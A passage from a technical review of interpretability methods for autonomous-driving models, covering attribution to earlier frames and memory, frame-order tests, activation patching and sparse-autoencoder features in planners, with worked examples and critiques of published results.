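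Neither account has led to a general fix. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call these failures, under either name, a persistent hazard of imitation learning. They use a human operator's interventions to train a small network to correct a larger model that controls a robot arm. If the small network receives the larger model's action as an input, it can learn to cancel that action and imitate the operator from scratch, and they prove that more data can't remove this solution. They fixed the problem by not giving the small network the larger model's action.

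## Attributing a decision to earlier frames and to memory

A driving model that uses the past can get information about a cyclist from earlier frames and from its memory, as well as from the current camera image. If an engineer covers the cyclist in the current image and the plan barely changes, either the cyclist didn't matter or the model got the same information from earlier frames or memory.

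### Three ways to carry the past

The simplest way to give a model information about the past is to stack frames, so that it receives several images, or features computed from them, at every step. *Fast-BEV* (2023) describes a model that builds a bird's-eye-view map from camera images and joins the features of three earlier frames to those of the current one. Covering an object in the current image leaves it visible in the other three. To reduce computation, Fast-BEV can save each frame's features and reuse them later. In that case, editing the old images without changing the saved features has no effect on the model's output.

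A recurrent model carries a state, a set of numbers that it updates with every frame. *BEVFormer* (2022) carries forward a bird's-eye-view map, realigns it to match the car's movement, and combines it with the new images. Covering the current image doesn't erase this earlier state, which still holds traces of frames that the car no longer stores.

Other models store a list of features or queries. StreamPETR, the detector in *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2023), keeps a queue with a fixed number of objects from each of the last few frames, including each object's position and velocity. If an engineer covers a pedestrian in the current image, the queue still holds enough information to estimate the pedestrian's current position.

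Some planners also store their own past plans. BridgeAD, from *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), passes earlier predictions and plans into the current step. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes StableDrive, which stores 18 vectors from the previous step, representing six candidate plans for each of three route commands. In such planners, a decision to brake can persist after the evidence for it is gone. Liu and colleagues show an older planner, MomAD, carrying an outdated plan forward until its path overlapped another vehicle six seconds ahead. StableDrive learns to suppress unreliable plans. On 189 moments chosen for braking, stopping or pulling away, it reduced planned collisions from 3.08% to 1.49% (about six cases to three). StableDrive also differs from MomAD in its training, so its memory may not explain the whole improvement.

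A heat map over the image can't show the influence of earlier frames or memory. In *Deep Steering*, Chi and Mu (2017) built a steering network that takes 15-frame clips, has two recurrent layers, and receives its own last predictions of speed, torque and wheel angle. Their VisualBackProp maps highlight lane markings and nearby vehicles, but can't show the effect of the fed-back predictions, which aren't part of the image. When they retrained the network without those predictions, its steering error rose by 14%, from 0.0637 to 0.0729.

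### Hiding an object from a memory

A one-number memory shows how much a single-frame test can miss. Let

h(t) = 0.9 h(t−1) + 0.1 x(t)

and let the steering equal h(t). Here x(t) is 1 if the camera shows a parked van in frame t and 0 if it doesn't. After the van has been in view for a long time, h is 1.

| Change | Steering | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the van in the current frame | 0.90 | 10% |
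| Hide it in the last 10 frames and recompute the memory | 0.35 | 65% |
| Hide it in the last 29 frames and recompute the memory | 0.05 | 95% |
| Hide it in the last 10 frames but keep the stored h(t−1) | 0.90 | 10% |
| Leave the images alone and set h(t−1) to 0 | 0.10 | 90% |

An engineer who hides the van only in the current frame would conclude that the van hardly affects the steering, even though it is the only thing affecting it in this example.

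The mask must therefore follow the object through time. A patch that stays at the same pixels may cover the van in one frame and bare road in the next. The engineer must also recompute the stored state, starting before the van came into view. In a 20-second recording with two frames a second, that can take 40 model runs per object instead of one. A region's score can depend on whether the earlier steps were also replayed with that region masked for BridgeAD, one of the planners that Yang and colleagues explained by occlusion. As with edited images, the ego history still records the car's reaction to the van.

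Clearing the whole memory is quicker, but it removes stored information about everything else as well as the van. An empty memory is at least a normal condition for BEVFormer, which has no history at the start of each sequence and uses a copy of its current queries instead.

### Why gradients fade

In the van example, the gradient of the steering with respect to the frame k steps back is 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ. It shrinks for older frames, which correctly reflects their smaller influence. But a gradient can also shrink or vanish even when the frame's influence does not.

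The chain rule gives the gradient for frame t of a recurrent network as

∂y/∂xₜ = ∂y/∂h_T × ∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ × … × ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ × ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

where T is the current step. Every step back adds another factor, so if the factors are mostly below 1, the product shrinks towards zero. In an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, a "forget gate" f between 0 and 1 sets how much of the memory survives each step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, approximate each factor as o(1 − tanh² c)f, where o is the output gate and c the memory cell. This overstates the fading somewhat, because the cell also passes directly from step to step, and that path picks up only the factor f. With f = 0.9, about 0.5% of the gradient on that path remains after 50 steps. With f = 0.99, about 61% remains.

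Ismail and colleagues tested the effect on synthetic sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. The values were random noise, except for a block of features that they raised in one class and lowered in the other. When the block came in steps 30 to 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used those steps. Yet the overlap between its saliency map and the block was 0.000. When the block came in the first 30 steps, the overlap was also 0.000, but accuracy was only 53.4%. The network had barely learned to use the block in that case, so there was little use of it for the map to show.

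The overlap score compares the size of the saliency values with the size of the inputs, so a faint map in the right place also scores close to zero. Even when the block was in the last 30 steps, where the LSTM classified it perfectly, the overlap was only 0.019. The maps themselves are better evidence of fading, because they showed importance only in the last few steps.

A memory that saturates causes a different problem. Suppose a model stores whether it has seen a roadworks sign using the rule h(t) = min(1, h(t−1) + x(t)), and the sign appears in three frames. As with the two cues in the braking rule min(1, r + l), the gradient for each frame is 0, and hiding the sign in any one frame leaves h at 1. Hiding it in all three frames lowers h to 0.

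Some models' code stops gradients from reaching earlier frames. StableDrive blocks gradients at its stored plans, and *Fast-BEV* notes that BEVFormer blocks them at its history during training to save computer memory. If an engineer draws a saliency map with that code unchanged, every frame behind the block scores exactly zero, however much it affects the output.

### Sharing the credit among moments

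Shapley values divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs, and they can treat each moment in a sequence as an input. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to apply them to a recurrent model. Freezing the memory and changing only the current input gives no credit to the past. Treating the memory as one extra input gives the past a single score. The paper's own method replaces inputs throughout the sequence and recomputes the memory each time, so every earlier event gets its own score.

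They applied it to a model that detects bank fraud. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. In one case, a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48 and the current transaction only 0.001, so an explanation that held the memory fixed would have missed almost everything that raised the score.

Testing every combination of eight frames takes 256 runs, but separating each frame into images from six cameras gives 48 images and about 281 trillion combinations. Bento and colleagues reduce the number by merging old events into one block when their total score is small, which cut the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. Repeated runs then agreed better, but the typical spread between runs was still 98% of the average score. A block's total can also be small because two large effects cancel out, so merging can hide an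 old event that mattered.

Neighbouring video frames usually show the same objects, which makes the scores harder to interpret. In the roadworks example, each of the three frames gets a third of the credit. If the sign had been in view for 30 frames, each would get a thirtieth, and no single frame would look important. Adding up the scores for all the frames that show an object is more useful than looking for the frame with the highest score.

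### Learning a mask over time

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, search for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the output. Their method, Dynamask, gives each feature i at each time t a mask value m between 0 and 1. One version replaces the input x with

m × x + (1 − m) × μ

where μ is the feature's average over nearby times. The method then adjusts all the mask values to keep the output close to the original while marking only a chosen share of the inputs as important.

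In one test, a recurrent network classified sequences of 200 steps. Each step had three features, only one of which determined the label at that time, so a perfect map would mark a third of the inputs. Dynamask marked 32% and integrated gradients marked 87%. Integrated gradients found slightly more of the important inputs (a recall score of 0.78, compared with 0.70) but also marked many irrelevant ones (a precision score of 0.56, compared with 0.88).

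Averaging over nearby times suits a signal that changes, such as a patient's blood pressure, but works badly for a car waiting at a red light. The light has looked the same for several seconds, so replacing it with its average removes nothing. The mask would then mark the light as unimportant even if it is the only reason the car is standing still. The same scene without the light is again the better baseline.

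### Which input, or which moment

A planner's motion history is a grid of channels, such as speed and yaw rate, over time. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency methods can find the informative cells in such a grid. They built 70 synthetic datasets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps, and raised or lowered the values in known cells to create two classes. They applied ten saliency methods to recurrent networks, a convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results only for models with over 95% accuracy.

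The methods often found the right moments but marked nearly every feature at those moments as important. Their rankings for the LSTM were hardly better than random. For a planner, such an attribution map might correctly identify the second when the car began to brake without distinguishing the influence of the speed reading from that of the yaw rate or the pedestrian.

Ismail and colleagues improved the saliency maps by scoring time steps and features separately. They mask a whole time step and measure how much the map changes, then mask individual features in the steps that matter, and multiply the two scores. For the convolutional network, this raised the plain gradient's combined precision and recall score (1 is perfect) from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. Some of the remaining error may not come from the maps, because a model can classify perfectly without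 using every informative input.

Attention over time can cause the same confusion. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a driving model to choose when to show the driver an explanation. The model receives scene descriptions, speed, steering angle and the distance to the car ahead at each time step. The driver can't tell from a large weight on one moment which of these inputs mattered.

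Later work has changed the ranking of the methods. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that the usual test is unfair to methods that find both positive and negative effects. If one frame adds 0.5 to the output and another subtracts 0.5, removing both at once changes nothing, so a map that correctly ranks them first scores zero. Their test removes inputs one at a time and adds up the size of each change, which gives 1 in this example. By this measure, on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, integrated gradients scored 0.342, while three newer methods scored 0.204, 0.027 and 0.013. Their own variant, which leaves random stretches of the sequence intact while it computes the gradients, scored 0.366, a lead about the size of the error margins.

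The benchmark's general warning from 2020 still holds, even if its comparisons between methods are out of date. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) found that integrated gradients marks unnecessarily large areas, which agrees with the 87% in Crabbé and van der Schaar's test. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used data with known answers and found that scores based on removing inputs were often wrong about which explanations were better. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), RISE and LIME came closest to the known answers on time series, but no method matched them closely.

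There is little evidence on attributing driving decisions to earlier frames or to memory. Most results for these methods come from synthetic data, hospital records and bank transactions. Each input in those datasets is a number with a fixed meaning, but a pixel may show a cyclist in one frame and a hedge in the next.

### Repeating, shuffling and dropping frames

Video allows simpler tests that change the order or number of frames without painting over any part of them. These tests differ in what they remove. The table shows a car approaching a road sign at 10 m/s, with a frame every half second. The apparent speeds are those a model would infer if it assumed the frames were still half a second apart.

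| Test | Distance to the sign in each frame (m) | Apparent speed (m/s) | Content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25, 20, 15, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | None |
| Repeat the current frame | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | Anything visible only earlier |
| Shuffle the earlier frames | 20, 25, 15, 10 | −10, 20, 10 | None |
| Drop every other frame | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 20, 20, 20 | Anything visible only in the dropped frames |
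| Shorten the window to two frames | 15, 10 | 10 | Anything visible only in the older frames |

Replacing earlier frames with copies of the current one removes motion but keeps the current scene. It can also remove content visible only in the earlier frames, such as a child who has just disappeared behind a parked van. Shuffling the frames keeps all the content but scrambles the motion. Dropping frames and closing the gaps makes everything seem to move faster. Shortening the window keeps recent motion but removes older content.

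In models that realign earlier frames using the car's recorded position, repeating a frame can make stationary objects seem to move. Suppose the current frame shows a parked car 10 metres ahead, and the engineer copies it into the slot for half a second ago. The recorded position for that slot is 5 metres further back, so realignment places the parked car 5 metres ahead of the camera's current position. The parked car then seems to have moved from 5 to 10 metres ahead in half a second, like a lead car travelling at 10 m/s. To avoid this, the engineer has to repeat the recorded position as well as the image. The motion history should also show the model's own car as stationary, or the model receives contradictory information about its speed.

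The conclusion also depends on which score is used. Cercola and colleagues found that repeating a frame stopped the driving model VaVAM's plans from overlapping an obstacle, but only because the plans became too short to reach it.

Shuffling the frames is most informative when it changes nothing, because the model then can't be relying on their order. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling slightly raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, from 0.2449 to 0.2506. Video models without a language component got much worse, so the order did contain useful information. A large drop is harder to interpret, since the model may depend on the order or may fail because the scene jumps backwards in time. *MIRTH* (2026) reports that a robot policy with a memory was sensitive to shuffling, and presents this as evidence that the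 policy uses the sequence of events.

These results concern faces and robot arms, so they provide little direct evidence about planners. They are still a reason to test VLAs, many of which build on general vision-language models. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) showed six general video-language models simulated clips of a car and asked simple questions, such as whether it was moving forwards or backwards. The answers were unreliable under every style of prompt, but a small amount of further training made them much better. A VLA trained on driving may therefore have overcome the weakness, and shuffling its frames would be an easy way to check.

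Chi and Mu dropped frames from their steering network's training data, rather than from the input to a finished model. When they kept only a quarter of the frames, the steering error roughly doubled, from 0.0652 to 0.1344. They suggest that the change in timing may be the cause. But the network also had a quarter as much data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of motion.

A longer history window doesn't always improve performance. In Fast-BEV, adding three earlier frames improved performance significantly, while StableDrive planned better with one step of history than with two or four. The models do different jobs, and StableDrive stores old plans, which include the planner's mistakes, while Fast-BEV stores images, which remain an accurate record of the past.

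### What sixteen frames add

Sharifullin, Jiang and Chew (2026), in *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction*, measured how much using several frames helps predict a driver's actions. They froze six image and video encoders and trained a small network on the output of each to predict steering and acceleration. They tested the predictions on 150 nuScenes scenes. The best encoder was V-JEPA2, a video model, which they ran with either one frame or 16.

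| V-JEPA2 input | Steering error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0.097 | 0.059 |
| 16 frames | 0.058 | 0.055 |

The extra frames cut the steering error by 40% and the acceleration error by only 7%. These reductions measure how useful the frames are for the task, but they don't show which of the 16 frames the small network relied on, or whether a planner given the same frames would use them.

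The reason for the gain is also uncertain. Sharifullin and colleagues describe the comparison as isolating temporal context, but the one-frame version used only the part of V-JEPA2 that handles single images, while the 16-frame version used the full video network. Giving the full network 16 copies of one frame would separate the benefit of motion from the benefit of the extra processing. If motion does explain the gain, the network may be detecting the car's current turn from the rotation of the view, which is a form of copying past actions. It would also help to score only the moments when the driver starts or ends a turn.

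### Maps that flicker

Saliency maps for successive frames often flicker, with a car bright in one frame and dark in the next. The flicker has several possible causes, and smoothing is a good remedy for only some of them.

One cause of flicker is the explanation method. RISE uses random masks, so it gives a slightly different map each time it runs on the same image. Averaging nine maps with independent noise reduces that noise to a third. Rescaling each map to fill the colour range can also cause flicker, because one bright patch makes everything else look darker. Using the same scale for the whole clip fixes this without smoothing.

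Flicker in the attribution map can also come from the model. When the planner is close to switching between two candidate plans, a tiny change in the image can change both the plan and the map. Liu and colleagues measure how far plans for the same future moments move from one step to the next, and on nuScenes, StableDrive's plans moved by 0.85 metres on average. If the map and the plan jump together, the flicker may accurately reflect an unstable planner, and smoothing the map would hide that instability.

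Smoothing also delays the map. If a pedestrian steps out, the average of the last nine frames shows only a ninth of the pedestrian's importance in the first frame. A running average has a further drawback. Suppose a model has no memory at all, and a display smooths its maps with the rule

displayed map = 0.9 × previous displayed map + 0.1 × new map

The van example uses the same equation. After the van disappears from view, it fades from the display exactly as it would fade from a recurrent model's memory, so a viewer can't tell whether the fading comes from the driving model or from the display.

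Dynamask can build smoothness into the explanation itself, with an optional penalty on changes in the mask from one time step to the next:

Σ |mₜ₊₁,ᵢ − mₜ,ᵢ|

Crabbé and van der Schaar present the penalty on frame-to-frame changes in importance as a matter of prior belief or preference. The penalty makes sense for a speed reading, which stays in the same channel. Applied to pixels, it penalises a correct map of a cyclist crossing the road, because the important pixels change with every frame. For pixels, the penalty should instead apply to changes in each object's importance as the object moves.

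An engineer can check whether smoothing has removed noise or information by fitting the mask with and without the smoothing penalty. If both masks preserve the plan equally well, the smoother one is easier to read and loses nothing. If the smoother mask preserves it less well, at least some of the flicker carried information. For other methods, the engineer can compute the map twice for the same frame and stored state to see how much of the flicker comes from the method alone.

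## Activation patching and sparse features inside driving models

Activation patching changes one internal value in the model while keeping the inputs fixed, then measures how the planned driving changes. Covering a van in the camera image, by contrast, changes everything the model computes from that image. An engineer can use patching to test whether a particular part of the network makes the car brake for a red light, which a heat map over the image can't show.

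### Swapping one activation

An activation is a value, or a list of values, that a network computes on the way from its inputs to its output. Patching works best with a counterfactual pair, such as a street with a red light and the same street with a green one, with the same ego history and route command. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure for text. For a planner it looks like this:

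1. Clean run: run the model on the red-light scene, store its activations, and record an output such as the planned braking, m_clean.
2. Altered run: run the model on the green-light scene and record the same output, m_altered.
3. Patched run: run the green-light scene again, but overwrite one activation with its stored red-light value. Let the later layers recompute, and record m_patched.
4. Compute the share of the effect that the swap restored: (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_clean − m_altered).
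5. Repeat for other activations.

If the model brakes at 4 m/s² for the red light, 0 for the green light and 3 m/s² after the swap, the share is 0.75. A model that samples its trajectories at random, as Alpamayo does, needs the same random numbers in every run, because otherwise the plan can change without any swap.

Comparing the activations of the two runs is easier than swapping them, but a difference in activations may have no effect on the plan. Panda and colleagues compared activations this way in Alpamayo 1, using their images with one object removed. In the 36-layer language model, the differences were flat up to about layer 15, then grew for buses and trucks but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. Most removals barely changed the activations at the token that passes the scene to the trajectory network.

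Panda and colleagues then split the removals at the median twice, once by the change at that token and once by the change in the plan's error. About 17% of removals combined a small change at the token with a large change in error, compared with the 25% expected if the two measures were unrelated. They infer that some influence reaches the trajectory network by another route. That may be right, but random sampling could also put removals in this group. Swapping the token's activation between the two runs would test their inference directly. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons can't identify which computations cause the change.

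### What to put in the activation's place

The simplest way to ablate an activation is to replace it with zero. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried this in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* on models that control robot arms. In one of them, X-VLA, setting any single layer to zero cut task success to 0% in all four groups of tasks. This doesn't establish that every layer is indispensable, because the network may just be unable to function with a layer of zeros.

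Another choice is the activation's average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. The average can still be unlike any real case, for example when it combines a left turn and a right turn.

They generally recommend swapping in an activation from another run, since the investigator then controls what changes. Swapping between red-light and green-light scenes finds the activations that carry the light's colour. It misses those that indicate only that a light is present, because they are the same in both runs. The investigator needs a pair of scenes, one with the light and one without, to find them.

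### Restoring an effect and breaking it

The steps above try to restore braking in a scene where the car doesn't brake. An investigator can also do the reverse by copying green-light activations into the red-light run to see which swap stops the braking. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two directions can give different results, and two of the earlier braking rules behave the same way. In the table, both cues are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run.

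| Braking rule | Restore one cue in the altered run | Break one cue in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, r + l) | Braking rises from 0 to 1 | Braking stays at 1 |
| r × l | Braking stays at 0 | Braking falls from 1 to 0 |

Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for an effect, and breaking it tests whether it is necessary. Breaking one cue at a time misses both cues in the first car, where either is enough, and restoring one at a time misses both in the second, where the effect requires the two together.

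Restoring a late activation also restores whatever the earlier layers put into it. In the planner of Gagvani and colleagues, a single 384-number query vector carries all the image information that the trajectory outputs depend on. Swapping the whole final query would therefore restore braking completely in every scene, but it wouldn't show how the network produced the braking. Path patching is more precise because it lets the swapped value reach only one chosen later component. It can show whether an activation affects braking directly or through other components.

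### The gradient shortcut

Exact patching needs another run of the model for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect of swapping a ≈ (a_clean − a_altered) · ∂m/∂a

The formula takes the slope from the altered run and assumes that it stays constant up to the clean value, so the formula has the same weakness as plain gradients.

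The planner of Gagvani and colleagues, for instance, computes acceleration as 8 tanh(u) m/s², where u is a raw network output. If a swap changes u from 0 to −3, the car goes from no braking to braking at 7.96 m/s². Extrapolating from the slope at u = 0 gives a change of 24 m/s². For the reverse swap, extrapolating from the slope at u = −3 gives a change of only 0.24 m/s².

The size of the error depends on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to two robot policies and compared the shortcut with exact patching. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is no better than chance. In π0.5, the methods disagreed most when directions such as "left" and "right" were reversed. In several layers, the shortcut then gave an effect close to zero, while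 exact patching found a large effect with the opposite sign. Of the changes they tried, this one most resembles a change of route command, so anyone who uses the shortcut on a planner should check a sample of its results with exact patching.

### Where patching misleads

Ablation can understate a component's importance if the network has a backup for it. In language models, researchers have found components that take over when another is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating a component that normally contributes 1 would make it appear to contribute 0.3. In a driving model, a second pathway for detecting red lights could hide the importance of the first.

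Unnatural inputs or activations can also produce misleading effects. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making the altered run: adding random noise to key words and replacing them with similar words. When they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. In another task, noise made a helpful component look harmful. They recommend replacement because it gives the model an ordinary input. In a driving model, editing a traffic light in the camera image is closer to replacing a word, while blanking the whole image is closer to adding noise.

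The planner's final pick is a poor measure of a swap's effect, because a swap can change the scores without changing the pick. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a continuous measure, such as the difference between two scores. For a planner, these could be the scores for stopping and continuing. A swap that only damages the network may also narrow the difference, so they advise checking each score separately.

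### Finding features to patch

Patching tests whether an activation matters, but someone still has to decide what it represents. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks store more features than they have units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these features. It rewrites an activation x as a short list of active features z, then rebuilds x from them:

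z = TopK(Wx), x̂ = Dz

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W and D to make the rebuilt activation x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the activation. To patch a feature, the investigator changes its value in z, rebuilds the activation, and runs the rest of the model on the result.

With an SAE in place, the model runs on reconstructed activations, and a close reconstruction doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Grant and colleagues trained an SAE that explained over 95% of the variation in a robot policy's averaged activations. Running the policy on the SAE's reconstructions cut task success from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the averaging had removed the distinction between approaching an object and grasping it. Studies should therefore report how well the model performs with the SAE in place and nothing else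 changed.

### Features that affect GTRS's scores

Motzkus and Bernhard applied these methods to two planners that score candidate trajectories. GTRS has a separate scoring head for each requirement, while iPAD predicts one overall score. They placed an SAE just before the scoring stage, where each candidate has its own activation. The SAE they chose for GTRS has 256 features, of which 64 can be active at once.

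They first used attribution patching to estimate each feature's influence on each head. For the strongest features, they then measured the influence exactly by replacing the feature with its dataset average z̄ᵢ:

Iₕᵢ = average of | fₕ(z) − fₕ(z with zᵢ set to z̄ᵢ) |

where fₕ is the output of head h. They kept a connection if its influence exceeded a set fraction of the strongest one for that head. Every head therefore keeps at least one feature, however small the effect.

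The average is also an awkward replacement for a sparse feature. Suppose a feature is 2 in a quarter of scenes and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.5. Patching it to 0.5 weakens the feature where it is active and turns it on weakly everywhere else. Zero is a more natural choice because the feature is already 0 in most scenes.

One group of features responded to a vehicle ahead. Motzkus and Bernhard examined the ten scenes where each of these features responded most strongly, and found that the group influenced every scoring head. Feature 58, for example, changed the traffic-light score. They attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close in front often coincides with a junction or a red light. The same confusion appeared in the earlier example of a network that can't distinguish a red light from the brake lights ahead.

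The patching shows that feature 58 affects the traffic-light score in those scenes, but its "car ahead" label is less certain. If many of the ten scenes show queues at traffic lights, the feature may represent the queue or the junction rather than the car. Removing the car from the images and leaving the light, then doing the reverse, would help to settle this. The label has some support, because the same features had a much stronger influence on the collision heads for candidates that would hit the car in front.

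They also removed iPAD's camera inputs one at a time. Removing the rear camera left the features unchanged, and they found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. These results are good evidence that iPAD ignores the rear camera. One possible reason is that the benchmark penalises only collisions for which the car is at fault, which usually excludes being hit from behind, so training towards that score would do little to encourage use of the rear camera. Removing the camera and comparing the plans would have been enough to detect that iPAD ignores it, without an SAE.

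### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then permanently set three features of GTRS to zero. These were feature 177, which had lowered several of the heads' scores, and features 59 and 71, which were closely related to it. The table shows NAVSIM's extended score and its parts, all on a scale where 1 is best.

| Measure | SAE inserted | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
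| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The removal makes GTRS drive less far along its route but leave the road less often. Its score for staying on the drivable area rose by 17% in relative terms, and its overall score rose by 19%. Leaving the drivable area reduces a plan's score to zero, so staying on it more often probably explains most of the overall gain.

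It is harder to say whether the removal repaired a fault. GTRS scored 0.524 without the SAE, so the gain over the original planner is 0.069 rather than 0.096. Motzkus and Bernhard also trained SAEs with 1,024 and 128 features. With these inserted and nothing removed, the planner scored 0.552 and 0.418 respectively. Inserting an SAE can therefore raise or lower the score by an amount comparable to the gain.

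Choosing features by their effects can also overfit to the test set, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe no separate set of drives for choosing their three features. If removing any one feature changed the score only by chance, typically by 0.01, the best of 256 removals would still look like a gain of almost 0.03, and there are about 2.8 million ways to remove three. They lowered this risk by choosing features by their influence on the scoring heads instead of searching for the highest driving score. The consistent shift towards cautious driving also looks like a real effect, but the size of the gain remains doubtful until someone repeats the test on other data.

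A fair repeat would choose the features on some drives and measure the score once on others. It should hold out whole drives, because NAVSIM contains several moments from the same drive and several visits to the same place. Motzkus and Bernhard took this precaution when they tested whether SAE features encode speed and route. It would also help to compare the result with removing three random features of similar strength, and with a version of GTRS that plans to drive more slowly. If the slower version gains as much, removing the three original features probably helps only by reducing speed.

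### How much the image contributes

Gagvani and colleagues studied a smaller planner that was well suited to this work. Its query starts with only the ego history and route command, and gains visual information as it passes through four transformer blocks. The team trained an SAE on the final query, with 384 features and up to 24 active at a time.

Features that tended to be active in the same scenes formed four groups. Two corresponded to straight driving, one slow and one fast, and the other two to left and right turns. The group with the highest activation matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes. This is partly expected, because the command is a direct input to the query.

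To separate the effects of the inputs, they used a factorial design, running each of 9,000 images with every combination of the three route commands and two ego histories, one for a stationary car and one for steady driving at 5.96 m/s. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs and their interactions.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image | 14.3% |
| Route command | 26.1% |
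| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Route and history together | 16.9% |
| Image and route together | 7.2% |
| Image and history together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image is involved in about a third of the variation, half of it through interactions with the other inputs. Gagvani and colleagues argue that these interactions would be zero if the features merely copied the route and history, but the SAE itself can create interactions. It rescales each activation to the same length and keeps only the 24 largest features, so a change in the image can push out a route feature even if the planner just adds image and route information together. The 14.3% of variation due to the image alone doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that visual information reaches the query.

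The shares also depend on the input values the researchers chose. They compared a stationary car with one moving at 6 m/s. If a feature rises in proportion to speed, histories at 2 and 4 m/s would produce a ninth as much variation. The table also reports variation in the features rather than in the plan, and a feature can vary a lot without affecting the trajectory. The figures therefore don't show that the route matters nearly twice as much as the camera for driving.

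### Image edits and feature steering

Gagvani and colleagues also edited the images while holding the route and ego history fixed. They ran a vision-language model on 1,000 scenes, and it proposed a plausible edit for 615. The main analysis used 193 changes from green light to red, 95 from red to green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop, and a few features shifted strongly.

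The edits did not always work as intended. In one case, the editor added a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it put the pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. Such errors could have caused some of the changes in the features.

To see what each feature does, the researchers increased its value and reran the last stage of the planner, a method called steering. They did this in the 64 scenes where the feature was naturally most active. Several features had consistent effects. For example, increasing feature 137 made the planner brake harder in all 64 scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average.

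Finally, Gagvani and colleagues compared the two experiments. If a feature rises when a red light appears, and the planner uses it to stop, increasing the feature should produce braking. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172. The researchers describe the alignment as consistently positive and "moderate in magnitude".

I would call the link between a feature's response to the edit and its steering effect weak. The correlation of 0.172 means that the response accounts for 3% of the variation in the steering effect. The 61% sign agreement may not be far above chance either, since chance is 50% only if positive and negative effects are equally common. If 70% of the features rise after an edit and 70% increase braking when steered, the signs will match 58% of the time even if the two are unrelated. The features compared were also those that responded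 most to the edits, so the figure may not hold for the rest.

Differences between the two experiments could explain the mismatch. A red light changes many features at once, and the planner may respond to the combination. The steering experiments change one feature, often in quite different scenes. Patching between the edited image pairs would avoid both problems. With the images and activations they already had, the researchers could take the features that changed most, copy their values from the red-light run into the green-light run, and measure how much of the braking returned.

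Gagvani and colleagues also used the sparse features to help the planner choose among its 50 candidates, which reduced its average error by 3.44%. The same correction trained on the raw query reduced it by 2.74%. Since the planner's average error is 1.40 metres, using the sparse features instead of the raw query reduced the error by about one more centimetre.

### What features add to a saliency map

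A saliency map shows which parts of the image the model's output is sensitive to, while a feature may show what the model has detected there. Features can also represent speed or the route, which have no location in the image. Changing a feature tests its effect directly, whereas checking a saliency map requires a separate experiment, such as moving or removing the highlighted object.

Features can also distinguish what the model detects from how that affects its choice. In one GTRS scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight. A heat map showing only the size of the effect would highlight the markings without showing that they favoured a different manoeuvre.

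Naming the features still takes judgement. Researchers usually name a feature after what the scenes where it is most active have in common, but any group of street scenes has many things in common. For example, feature 137 in the planner of Gagvani and colleagues belongs to the group for fast driving on straight roads. An engineer might call it "open road" because of those scenes, even though its effect is to brake.

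Other features show the same mismatch. Gagvani and colleagues compared the driving behavior each feature accompanies in unedited scenes with the behavior it produces when steered. The direction matched for 56.7% of the features for braking, but only 40.3% for the curvature of the path. Steering a feature that is active in sharp turns was therefore more likely to straighten the path than to bend it further.

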